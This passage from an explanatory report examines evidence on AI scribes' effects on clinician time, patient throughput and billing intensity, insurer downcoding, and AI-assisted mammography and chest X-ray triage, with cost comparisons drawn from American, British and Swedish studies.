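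The number of visits rose far less. Physicians had five or six more a month, or about 1.3 a week. That is more than the other studies found, but close to the one extra visit a week among the heaviest users at the five centres. Physicians also recorded about three more visits a month at the two highest levels of complexity. The rest of the gain in wRVUs is hard to account for. Even if all six extra visits were of the most complex kind, worth 16.8 wRVUs in total, and three existing visits moved from the simple to the complex rate, adding 4.5, the total would be about 21 wRVUs. Aslim and colleagues report an increase of 35. The remainder may come from procedures or other services, or from changes in how physicians recorded their work.

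The percentage is also uncertain. Aslim and colleagues describe the 35 wRVUs as 21% of an earlier monthly average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of 226.8. They argue that the shift towards complex visits reflects care that physicians delivered but had previously under-recorded. Even if so, better recording does not increase the number of patients seen, though it can raise the amount billed.

The Great Ormond Street Hospital evaluation is the main British evidence. Observers at five sites timed 104 clinicians, who each saw about ten patients as usual and then about ten using Tortus, an AI note-taking tool. The median consultation fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes, and the share of it spent talking to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. An earlier, smaller pilot in the hospital's own clinics found that clinicians had more time for patients but consultation length did not change.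 Observers in both studies measured consultations, not the number of patients a clinic saw.

Two other sites reported patient numbers. In the emergency department of St George's Hospital, 24 clinicians saw an average of 9.10 patients per shift before they had the scribe and 10.36 afterwards, which the evaluation reports as a 13.4% rise. This is the most direct sign of extra capacity in any of the British results, but the department had no comparison group, so the rise may have come from more people arriving or other staff joining the shifts. Only 24 of the department's 90 staff used the tool, so they could also have taken patients whom their colleagues would otherwise have seen. At the London Ambulance Service, seven clinicians shortened their average call of 58.4 minutes by 2.8 minutes but did not see more patients per shift.

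Great Ormond Street Hospital then commissioned York Health Economics Consortium, a research consultancy, to work out what the St George's results would mean for England. Its model gives 9,259 extra emergency attendances a day and £659 million a year in added clinical capacity. These figures are projections from one department, and they depend on three assumptions that nobody has tested:

- All 11,055 emergency doctors in England would save as much time as the 24 volunteers.
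- They would use 80% of the saved time to see more patients.
- Enough extra patients would be waiting for them. Emergency departments do not control how many people arrive, so in practice faster doctors might shorten waits without raising attendances much.

The daily figure is also too high because it counts every doctor as working every day, while the model elsewhere assumes 220 shifts a year. Using that assumption would bring the average to about 5,600 a day. The £659 million is the number of extra attendances multiplied by the average cost of one, and it represents freed capacity rather than cash savings.

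### Why the estimates differ

The four studies that counted output used different comparisons, and they did not all count the same thing.

| Study | Period | Compared with | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | June 2023 to August 2025 | Colleagues without access | 1.7% more visits |
| UCSF | January 2023 to April 2025 | Physicians who did not adopt a scribe | 2.8% more visits, 5.8% more relative value units |
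| Aslim and colleagues | May 2024 to November 2025 | Physicians who got access later | 5 to 6 more visits a month, about 20% more wRVUs as reported |
| Great Ormond Street Hospital, emergency site | Within May 2024 to April 2025 | The same clinicians beforehand | 13.4% more patients per shift |

The estimates differ partly because of how often clinicians used the tool. Observers in the London clinics timed consultations in which the clinician was using the scribe, while Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone with access, including those who hardly used it. The estimated effect of using a scribe in a consultation will normally be larger than the estimated effect of a hospital buying one, and a manager planning appointments needs the second estimate.

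The time saved also depends on how long notes took before. Clinicians at St George's spent about 12 minutes per patient on notes before they had the scribe, and it saved them about six. At Stanford, notes for visits without a scribe took a little over four minutes on average, so a scribe could not have saved six. The hospitals also measured time differently. St George's recorded how long the first entry in the record took to complete, whereas Stanford's software counted only the time the physician was active.

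Pay may explain some of the American results. Physicians' contracts often combine a salary with a bonus that depends largely on wRVUs, so a physician can earn more by using a spare half hour to see more patients or record a visit more fully. Doctors in an NHS emergency department have no such bonus, so pay does not explain the gain at St George's.

Most of these studies also relied on volunteers. At four of the five centres in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe. Great Ormond Street Hospital lists self-selection among the limitations of its evaluation, which difference-in-differences analysis cannot fully correct for. The UCLA trial assigned clinicians at random, which could correct for it, but reported only time and survey scores, not the number of patients seen.

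Suppliers took part in some of the research. Abridge provided usage data and administrative support to Aslim and colleagues. Tortus worked with the Great Ormond Street team throughout and kept improving its product, though each site used one version during its data collection. Supplier involvement does not make the results wrong, but a company has more reason to help with research at a hospital where its product is doing well. The systematic review also found that studies of Abridge and DAX Copilot dominate the literature.

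Finally, the two randomised trials tested products from late 2024 and early 2025, and the Singapore scribe used GPT-4o, which is several generations old. Newer models should produce drafts that need fewer corrections, so current products may save more time than these studies found. In London, clinicians at the later sites were more willing to recommend Tortus than those at one of the first, after improvements to the software, templates and training. But better drafts would not by themselves add appointments to a clinic's timetable, and they would not help doctors who never turn the scribe on.

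### Where the saved time goes

Very few studies have examined what clinicians do with the time they save. For the Health Foundation's *How would clinicians use time freed up by technology?* (2024), the research group Evidence Centre searched for studies of how digital and telephone technology affects health workers' time. About 35,500 studies mentioned the subject, but only 28 described how staff used the time. The search relied mainly on abstracts and could have missed some of these descriptions, so the Health Foundation cautiously puts the share at under 1%.

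The charity also surveyed 560 British clinicians between November 2023 and January 2024, asking what they would do if technology freed some of their time. If they gained one hour a week and could choose only one use for it, 27% would spend it on patient care, 17% would reduce their overtime and 13% would work on improving their service. In primary care, reducing overtime was the most common choice (27%), followed by patient care (23%).

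When asked how they would use three freed hours a week, with up to three choices, 46% of respondents said they would spend some of the time on patients. They allotted an average of 106 minutes to this, or 59% of the three hours. Multiplying 46% by 59% gives 27% of all the freed time, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. This is the best available guess at the share of freed time that goes to patients, which is used in the formula for a faster professional's output, but it comes from a hypothetical question. The Health Foundation warns against treating it as a general rule or an upper limit.

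The 27% figure is still far below the 80% used in the model for England's emergency departments, and substituting it would cut the projected gain by about two-thirds. Nobody has measured the figure for emergency departments, but it may well be higher than 27%, because a doctor on shift with a full waiting room has less choice about what to do next than a GP finishing her notes in the evening.

How a department schedules its clinics may affect the number of patients seen more than its staff's preferences do. The Health Foundation describes an Australian rheumatology department that introduced an electronic system for monitoring patients' drugs. The department used the time saved to increase its nurse-led clinics from two to four a week, and the number of patients seen rose from 34 to 99. However, the system was not a note-taking tool, and the figures come from one hospital.

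Without such a change, saved minutes are hard to use. In *Ambient voice technology in health care*, a blog post for the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, Shand and Morris (2026) distinguish outputs, such as minutes saved, from outcomes, such as more appointments, safer care or staff who stay in their jobs. Most evaluations measure only the time saved. Shand and Morris say that without deliberate planning this time often becomes "breathing space". The next phase of their NHS evaluation is due to follow the tools at several sites, examining costs and whether the expected benefits appear.

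The Dutch GPs' accounts fit this description. Most said they ran less far behind schedule. One used the time to deal with more complaints in a single consultation, which is extra care that would not show up in a count of visits. Others caught up on tasks for the practice.

### Less tiring work

In the UCLA trial, physicians with either scribe reported less work exhaustion and a lighter mental load than those without one. On a 0-to-400 scale of work burden, scores fell by 39.9 points more with DAX Copilot than in the comparison group, and by 31.7 points more with Nabla. DAX Copilot saved its users no measurable time, so a shorter day probably doesn't explain why their work felt lighter.

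Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the study at five centres, also says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are too modest to fully explain the falls in burnout that earlier studies found. Clinicians in the London evaluation offer some likely reasons. They no longer had to remember one patient's details while seeing the next, and several could look at the patient instead of the screen. Observers in Singapore measured clinicians making eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, up from 69.6% without it.

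The evidence on burnout is mixed. UW Health reports a clinically meaningful fall in burnout scores in the Wisconsin trial. The American medical group whose logs showed 13.6 minutes saved a day found no significant change. According to the systematic review, a hospital adopting a scribe could see no improvement in burnout. Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool can improve their scores, and most studies are too short to show whether any effect lasts.

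Patients noticed less change than their doctors did. The Dutch study found no difference in patients' ratings of their consultations. In London, patients were about equally satisfied with and without the scribe, but their ratings were already high, which left little room for improvement.

AI scribes may add capacity in the long run by keeping tired clinicians in their jobs, but few evaluations look at retention, so the size of this effect is unknown. Using the saved time for more appointments may also work against it. Some of the London clinicians feared that managers would expect them to see one patient after another once their notes took less time. One said that typing up a consultation had been part of how she thought it through.

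## Who pays for the tools and for the higher bills?

An AI scribe costs an American clinic roughly $300 to $500 per clinician per month, according to Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. Saving a clinician a few minutes a day does not cover this cost, because the clinic's wage bill stays the same. The clinic can recover the money by seeing more patients or by charging more for the patients it already sees. In the United States, charging more is often easier, and insurers, employers and patients then pay for the scribe.

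### How a fuller note becomes a higher bill

American doctors bill an office visit under a code that reflects its complexity. For patients the practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215 (levels 1 to 5). Since 2021 the level has depended mainly on how difficult the medical decisions were or how much time the doctor spent.

Suppose a woman sees her doctor to renew her blood pressure tablets. The doctor also asks about her diabetes, looks at her last blood sugar result and leaves the treatment as it is. He is running late, so he writes only about her blood pressure. His note shows one stable long-term illness and a prescription, which justifies billing at level 3. An AI scribe would have recorded the diabetes too, and a note with two stable long-term illnesses and a prescription justifies level 4 for the same care.

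*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health, gives an example in which two such codes differ by $10 to $40. If her insurer allows $100 for level 3 and $130 for level 4, and she pays 20% of each bill, level 4 costs her $6 more and the insurer $24 more. If her plan has a yearly deductible of a few thousand dollars, she may owe the whole $30. The insurer later recovers its share through higher premiums, which she and her employer pay.

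The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, describes both routes in *Administrative AI* (2026) and adds that insurers also raise premiums in advance when they expect more expensive codes. The accounting firm PwC expects medical costs in American employers' health plans to rise by 9% in 2027. According to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026), PwC counts AI documentation software among the largest drivers and attributes the effect more to how providers code care than to people using more care.

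Hospital stays offer a similar opportunity. Insurers usually pay one sum per admission, and the sum rises if the record lists certain complications or other illnesses. Coding software can search notes and laboratory results for these conditions. Health economists use the term "coding intensity" for how complex, and therefore how expensive, a provider's recorded visits and diagnoses are.

### What the billing records show

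Insurers produced the best-known estimate. In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of health insurers that cover one in three Americans, announced that AI-enabled coding might account for about $2.3 billion of extra spending nationwide. Its data analytics partner, Blue Health Intelligence, did the research.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coding rose fastest, the share of admissions coded as complex went from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals it rose by 4.2 percentage points. Because the hospitals were grouped by growth, a gap was inevitable and proves little by itself. But the fastest-growing hospitals started below the rest and finished above them, so they were doing more than catching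 up.

Wennberg and colleagues looked at anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. At the hospitals with the largest increases, the share of maternity admissions with this diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share of mothers who received a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Transfusion is an imperfect check, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron. One insurer audited maternity records at a hospital system whose rate had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The audit is the strongest evidence of overbilling in the analysis because the auditors read patients' charts, but the insurer chose an extreme case and used its own specialist.

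The link to AI is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues inferred it from timing, without comparing hospitals that had bought AI tools with hospitals that had not. They acknowledge that coding intensity was already rising in the 2010s, when people searched the charts by hand. They attribute about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity from all causes. The $2.3 billion is even less certain, because $1.67 billion of it is outpatient spending and their analysis covers only inpatient claims.

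In September 2026 BCBSA published a second estimate, which put the extra cost to its member plans at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), a news report, says about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved patients into higher-paid categories. According to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice-president of clinical affairs, accepted that some of the rise may be correct coding but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely. Upcoding means billing for more complex care than the patient needed or received.

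Trilliant Health studied outpatient visits at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels (4 and 5) rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. Most of that period came before scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a level changed partway through. The study had no comparison group, but Trilliant Health had earlier found that the share of visits billed at level 4 across American physician offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase might have happened without AI.

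Studies that compare doctors with and without a scribe are better evidence that the tools affect coding. At UCSF, physicians who adopted one billed 5.8% more relative value units but saw only 2.8% more patients. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's executive director, said that insurers and health systems both told a closed meeting that scribes were clearly increasing coding intensity (Trang, 2026). But in April 2026 Pearson also said that there was not yet good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely (Axios, *AI's unintended consequences*, 2026). In July, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending for Congress, still called the overall effect on spending uncertain (*Science & Tech Spotlight*, 2026).

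### Whether the higher codes are justified

Hospitals and software suppliers reply that the new codes record work doctors had always done. Allison Oakes, Trilliant Health's chief research officer, says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that doctors had probably been undercoding, perhaps because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for overbilling. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also argues that hospital patients are sicker than they were, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. By its figures, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that measure from the same codes that are in dispute, so the rise is not independent evidence that patients are sicker.

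Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy across unrelated health systems. But these systems all face the same payment rules, so each could respond in the same way without any agreement. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that many of the added diagnoses are genuine, but that some raise the payment without influencing the patient's care.

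Researchers could use the recordings to tell better records from inflated ones. They could record visits by two randomly chosen groups of doctors, give draft notes to only one group, and have independent coders assign a billing level to every visit without knowing what the clinic billed. If doctors without drafts bill below the coders' level and doctors with drafts match it, the scribe is correcting undercoding. If doctors with drafts bill above it, the scribe is inflating bills. For hospital stays, independent auditors could check a random sample of charts for the test results and treatment that each added diagnosis should involve.

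Trilliant Health says the evidence for such audits already exists because scribes create a digital record of each visit. However, some tools do not keep recordings or transcripts, according to GAO, and there are few independent studies of accuracy.

Even if every higher code were correct, insurers would pay more for the same appointments. That may be fair to doctors whose patients are unusually ill. Participants at PHTI's meeting generally favoured adjusting the price of each service to offset the increase.

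### Automatic downcoding

Some insurers have responded with software of their own. It picks out claims for high-level visits that look unusual, for example because a doctor bills more of them than colleagues with similar patients. The insurer then pays for a lower-level visit, which is called downcoding. The American Hospital Association says that insurers often do this without reading the medical record and often reverse the decision when the provider appeals. But somebody at the practice first has to notice the underpayment and write the appeal. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, warns that practices that do not check their payments risk losing significant revenue.

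Downcoding can also reduce payments to doctors who have never used a scribe. A rural doctor with many elderly patients may type short notes and bill a lot of level 4 visits because the patients are ill. An algorithm that looks for outliers may cut those payments, even though the practice gained nothing from AI. PHTI notes that providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny from state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the practice. Nobody yet knows how much downcoding has saved.

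Insurers and providers also use AI in prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Each round of a request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Software lowers the cost of each round but makes it easier to start another. One provider told PHTI, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." PHTI found no evidence that AI has reduced the overall cost of the process.

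### What a clinic gets for its licence

A licence at $300 to $500 a month costs $3,600 to $6,000 per clinician per year. Estimates of what a scribe brings in vary widely. One study in *JAMA Network Open*, reported by Axios, found extra billing of $3,044 per physician per year. This matches UCSF's 1.81 extra relative value units a week at $32.35 each, the rate Medicare paid in 2025. The table below values the extra units found by Aslim and colleagues at the same rate, and the extra visits found by Rotenstein and colleagues at an assumed $100 each. It also includes two figures from suppliers' publicity, one from a case study of the scribe Suki (cited by PHTI) and one claimed by Ambience (cited by Wennberg and colleagues).

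| Evidence | Extra revenue per clinician per month | Left after a $300 licence | Left after a $500 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, about 2.1 extra visits | $210 | −$90 | −$290 |
| UCSF, 7.8 extra units | $254 | −$46 | −$246 |
| Suki case study | $1,004 | $704 | $504 |
| Ambience's claim of $13,000 a year | $1,083 | $783 | $583 |
| Aslim and colleagues, 35 extra units | $1,132 | $832 | $632 |

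Clinics lose money under the two lowest estimates and make a good return under the others. Private insurers generally pay more than Medicare, which improves the return. At UCSF's rate of extra billing, a $300 licence would break even at an average payment of about $38 a unit, and a $500 licence at about $64. Suppliers have a reason to publicise their most successful customers, so a clinic should not base its plans on their figures.

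The table shows revenue, not profit. To cover the licence with extra visits at $100 each, a doctor needs three to five more appointments a month, and each one takes a room, a receptionist and some of the doctor's time. Billing an existing visit one level higher brings in $30, so the doctor would need to do this for 10 to 17 visits a month, or about one every day or two, at almost no added cost. So a clinic that pays for a scribe has a stronger financial reason to improve its coding than to see more people. Neprash expects some organisations to press clinicians for more visits as well, to recover the price of the licence.

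Two other savings could change the result. Coding software can save cash by replacing some of the staff who turn notes into bills. One developer claimed, in the GAO's account, that a five-hospital system cut its emergency departments' coding costs by more than $1 million a year. If a scribe kept a doctor from resigning, it would also save the cost of recruiting a replacement. But PHTI's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) concluded that it was too early to say whether scribes reduce resignations.

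### Costs that appear on no invoice

Software logs record most of the time a doctor spends correcting a draft, but not the time colleagues later spend reading the note. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which scribes modestly reduced the time clinicians spent on notes but made the notes longer. If a scribe saves a GP 45 seconds, but a specialist, a pharmacist and a nurse each need 15 seconds more to find what matters, the health service saves no time.

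Somebody also has to connect the software to the record system, train the staff and deal with faults. Rotenstein and colleagues found a saving of 13.4 minutes per eight hours of patient care. At that rate, a clinician who keeps using the tool would make up three hours of training in about 13 full clinic days. The clinic never recovers the training time of clinicians who stop using the tool, and it pays for their licences until it cancels them. Small practices spread the cost of technical support over fewer people, and the GAO warns that some may be unable to adopt the tools for this reason.

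Legal risk stays with the clinician. Shryock (2026) notes in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that doctors sign every AI-written note, and that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read these notes closely. Brady (2026) writes in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that mistakes in the notes can be hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Doctors can reduce the risk by checking each draft more carefully, but this uses up some of the time the scribe saved.

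Patients can face extra work as well as higher charges. Neprash gives the example of a preventive check-up that a scribe's fuller note turns into a visit about a medical problem. American insurance normally covers the check-up in full. If the patient mentions a sore knee and the clinic bills for that too, she may not find out until the bill arrives. She then has to work out what the billing code means, call the clinic and the insurer, and decide whether to dispute the charge. Studies of clinicians' time would not count the hours she spends on this.

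### Under a fixed budget

Most of this contest over bills disappears when a government sets the budget in advance. An English GP practice gets most of its income based on the patients on its list, so a fuller note about the same consultation brings in little or no extra money. English hospitals can receive more for some planned treatment when the record shows that the patient's case is more complicated, but the money comes from the same national budget and leaves less for other services. *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026) reports Pearson's argument that payment models will determine whether AI lowers costs.

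At American prices, AI scribe licences for a practice with ten doctors would cost $36,000 to $60,000 a year, and the practice would have to take the money from its other spending. A doctor who saves 13.4 minutes a day over 200 full clinic days gains about 45 hours a year, so each hour saved costs $80 to $134. For a doctor who works half as many clinic hours, each hour saved costs twice as much, because suppliers charge per user.

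The price per hour saved can be far higher. TechTarget reports that AI scribes at The Permanente Medical Group, a large Californian practice, saved about 15,000 hours over 2.5 million uses, or 22 seconds per use. PHTI puts this at roughly two hours per physician per year. At $3,600 to $6,000 for a licence, each of those hours would cost $1,800 to $3,000, and a practice could buy far more care by hiring someone. The Permanente result is an average over many doctors who used the tool lightly, so a practice that gave licences only to heavy users would pay less per hour saved.

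A fixed payment removes the incentive to record more illness only if the payment does not rise with recorded illness. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays a set sum per member, but the sum is higher for members with more diagnoses. Congress's advisers on Medicare reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans, according to the AHA. Neprash says some scribe suppliers already advertise that they can maximise the number and severity of diagnoses for providers paid in this way.

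## Can AI reading of scans ease a shortage of specialists?

Software that reads scans can sometimes remove a whole step of care, whereas an AI scribe speeds up a task that the doctor still has to finish. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening in Sweden. In a trial there, using AI cut the number of readings by radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, by 44%. Other services may gain much less, depending on how many radiologists read each scan, what happens to the patients the software flags, and whether the rules let anyone rely on its answer.

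### Removing the second reader

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months. Screening finds cancer in about five women per thousand, and a small tumour is easy to overlook in a long run of normal images. European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, with two radiologists examining each woman's images. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

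The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the standard reading by two radiologists or reading supported by a program called Transpara. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were instructed to look at the images before turning the marks on.

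The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the two-year follow-up reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
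| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with the program and made 44% fewer readings. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The radiologists' judgement still mattered, because they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations the program placed in its highest-risk 1%. Recalling all of them would have sent many healthy women for tests.

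The 44% saving is in the number of readings. The saving in hours is probably smaller, because most of the second readings that radiologists skipped were of normal mammograms, which take less time to read than doubtful ones.

### What the trial proved about missed cancers

Some cancers are found between screening appointments, often because the woman notices a lump. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the ones screening finds, so the trial mainly tested whether removing the second reader would lead to more of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

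MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an amount fixed in advance. The researchers set that limit at 20%. The standard group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so they would have tolerated up to about 2.11, or 35 more per 100,000. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a range of uncertainty from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method narrowly passed, because the top of that range was below 1.20.

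The same range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial supports the claim that dropping most second readings does not do much harm, but does not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The 12% reduction in the headlines comes from a difference of 11 cases, which chance could easily produce. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the reduction as non-significant.

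Gommers and colleagues found a significant rise in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have made the woman ill. Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. The 65 extra cases must be some mixture of tumours found early and tumours that would never have caused illness. If the next round of screening finds fewer cancers in the AI group, most of the extra cases were tumours found early.

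### The extra cancers and the cost

The program helped radiologists find 76 more cancers at screening. Each of those women then needed a biopsy and, in most cases, surgery, so some of the work moved from radiologists to pathologists and surgeons. Whether finding these cancers saves work later depends on what kind they were. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes, and 23 were still confined to where they began. The lowest-grade confined tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Both groups had about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above (73 and 76), so doctors had not yet been spared any of the harder treatment.

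Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, estimated the long-term cost of screening 1,000 women every two years from age 40 to 74. They used prices from Linköping University Hospital, where a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 mammograms in that time, or about €2.70 per reading. The hospital uses Transpara more cautiously than the trial did and still has two radiologists read mammograms that score 8 to 10. In the model, the software saved €20,703 of radiologists' time and cost €20,840 in licences.

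The financial saving disappears, but the hours saved are still useful if a hospital can't recruit radiologists. At 29 readings an hour, the 48,444 readings avoided in the MASAI trial would have taken about 1,670 hours, roughly one radiologist's working year.

Lyth and colleagues still predict an overall saving of €59,320 per 1,000 women, because cancers found earlier cost less to treat. They assumed that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screenings, which would cut these interval cancers by about half. In the final MASAI results, published later, interval cancers fell by an estimated 12% and may not have fallen at all, so much of the predicted saving may never appear.

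The British calculation is more favourable to AI. In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) simulated women invited for screening from age 50, using accuracy figures from another Swedish trial, which used a different AI program. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

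| Who reads the mammogram | Lifetime cost per woman invited, compared with two radiologists | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | – | 1,545 |
| One human reader and AI | £31 less | 1,506 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 1,535 |
| Two human readers and AI | £73 more | 1,491 |

In this model, AI saves money only when it replaces a human reader. Adding it to two readers prevents the most deaths but costs £317,423 per QALY gained, far above the £20,000 limit Hill and Roadevin used for good value. The result for AI alone is less certain than the saving suggests, because the uncertainty range for its health effect includes a loss. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* ranks the options differently, finding that AI working with a radiologist gives the best balance of cost and effectiveness and that AI alone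 leads to higher costs later.

The British and Swedish models differ on savings from reading mainly because they use very different costs per reading. Hill and Roadevin put the British staff cost at £25.11, after allowing for temporary staff, workload and settling disagreements. That is nearly eleven times the Swedish figure of €2.70 at 2023 exchange rates. At 29 readings an hour it would come to £728 an hour, so they must have assumed much slower reading or included substantial other costs. They put the software at £5.91 per screen, including set-up and oversight. If a British reading cost close to €2.70, replacing a reader with AI would raise the cost of reading.

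### Countries with one reader

Dropping the second reader saves work only in screening programmes that use two. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group of MASAI, a Swedish trial, made about 1.15 readings per woman, so an American clinic that copied the trial's procedure exactly would increase its radiologists' reading by about 15%.

AI could still help such a clinic find more cancers, but it would then be an added cost. ISPOR's *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a summary from a health economics society, describes an American simulation in which radiologists with AI missed 2.1 fewer cancers and raised 49 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. Breast cancer deaths fell by 0.13 per 1,000. The radiologists also found 21% more non-invasive cancers, many of which would never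 have caused harm but are expensive to treat. Each QALY gained cost $303,279, close to the British result for adding AI to two readers.

Double reading does not guarantee that AI will save radiologists' time either. Germany's screening programme has introduced AI widely, but it requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. AI cannot replace the second reader there unless the rules change.

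### Chest X-rays in English hospitals

The English NHS has put more effort into chest scans, with results that are much less like MASAI's. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 groups of hospitals to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The groups covered 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts (the organisations that run its hospitals). Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, from University College London and the Nuffield Trust, followed ten of the groups. Their paper, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), reports that the hospitals were meant to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools a month later. But the three groups they studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025 the tools were in use at 43 of the 66 trusts.

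The delay came from work that the timetable underestimated. Each group had to assess an average of 6.6 bids, and losing suppliers challenged some of the decisions. Trusts then had to connect the software to their own record systems, often one trust at a time because the systems differed. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection forms, and many would not accept another trust's. Clinicians and IT staff did much of this on top of their usual jobs, so, at least at first, the programme took up the time of the same scarce staff it was meant to relieve.

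The software also could not take over any reading once it was running. Staff had to finish their own assessment of a scan before they looked at the AI's, so checking the AI's was an extra step. The main remaining hope for saving time was that most of the tools could move urgent scans to the top of the queue.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at five English trusts. It analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs, with AI prioritisation switched on or off at random from day to day. The median time to a radiology report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 without. The median wait for a CT scan, the next test for suspected lung cancer, was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily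 be due to chance.

NHS guidance says that patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. Only 477 of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial were done that soon. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, the principal investigator, Woznitza, says the bottleneck is "everything that happens next", including the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. In an earlier, smaller study, some of the same researchers had radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, report them at once and send patients for CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study used no AI, which suggests that the hospitals needed a different appointment system more than a faster queue for reading X-rays.

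The trial also shows how much checking an AI scan reader can create. The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. But in 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, so a second look prompted by the AI might have helped them. Finding such patients would take more of the radiologists' time.

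### Skin checks without a dermatologist

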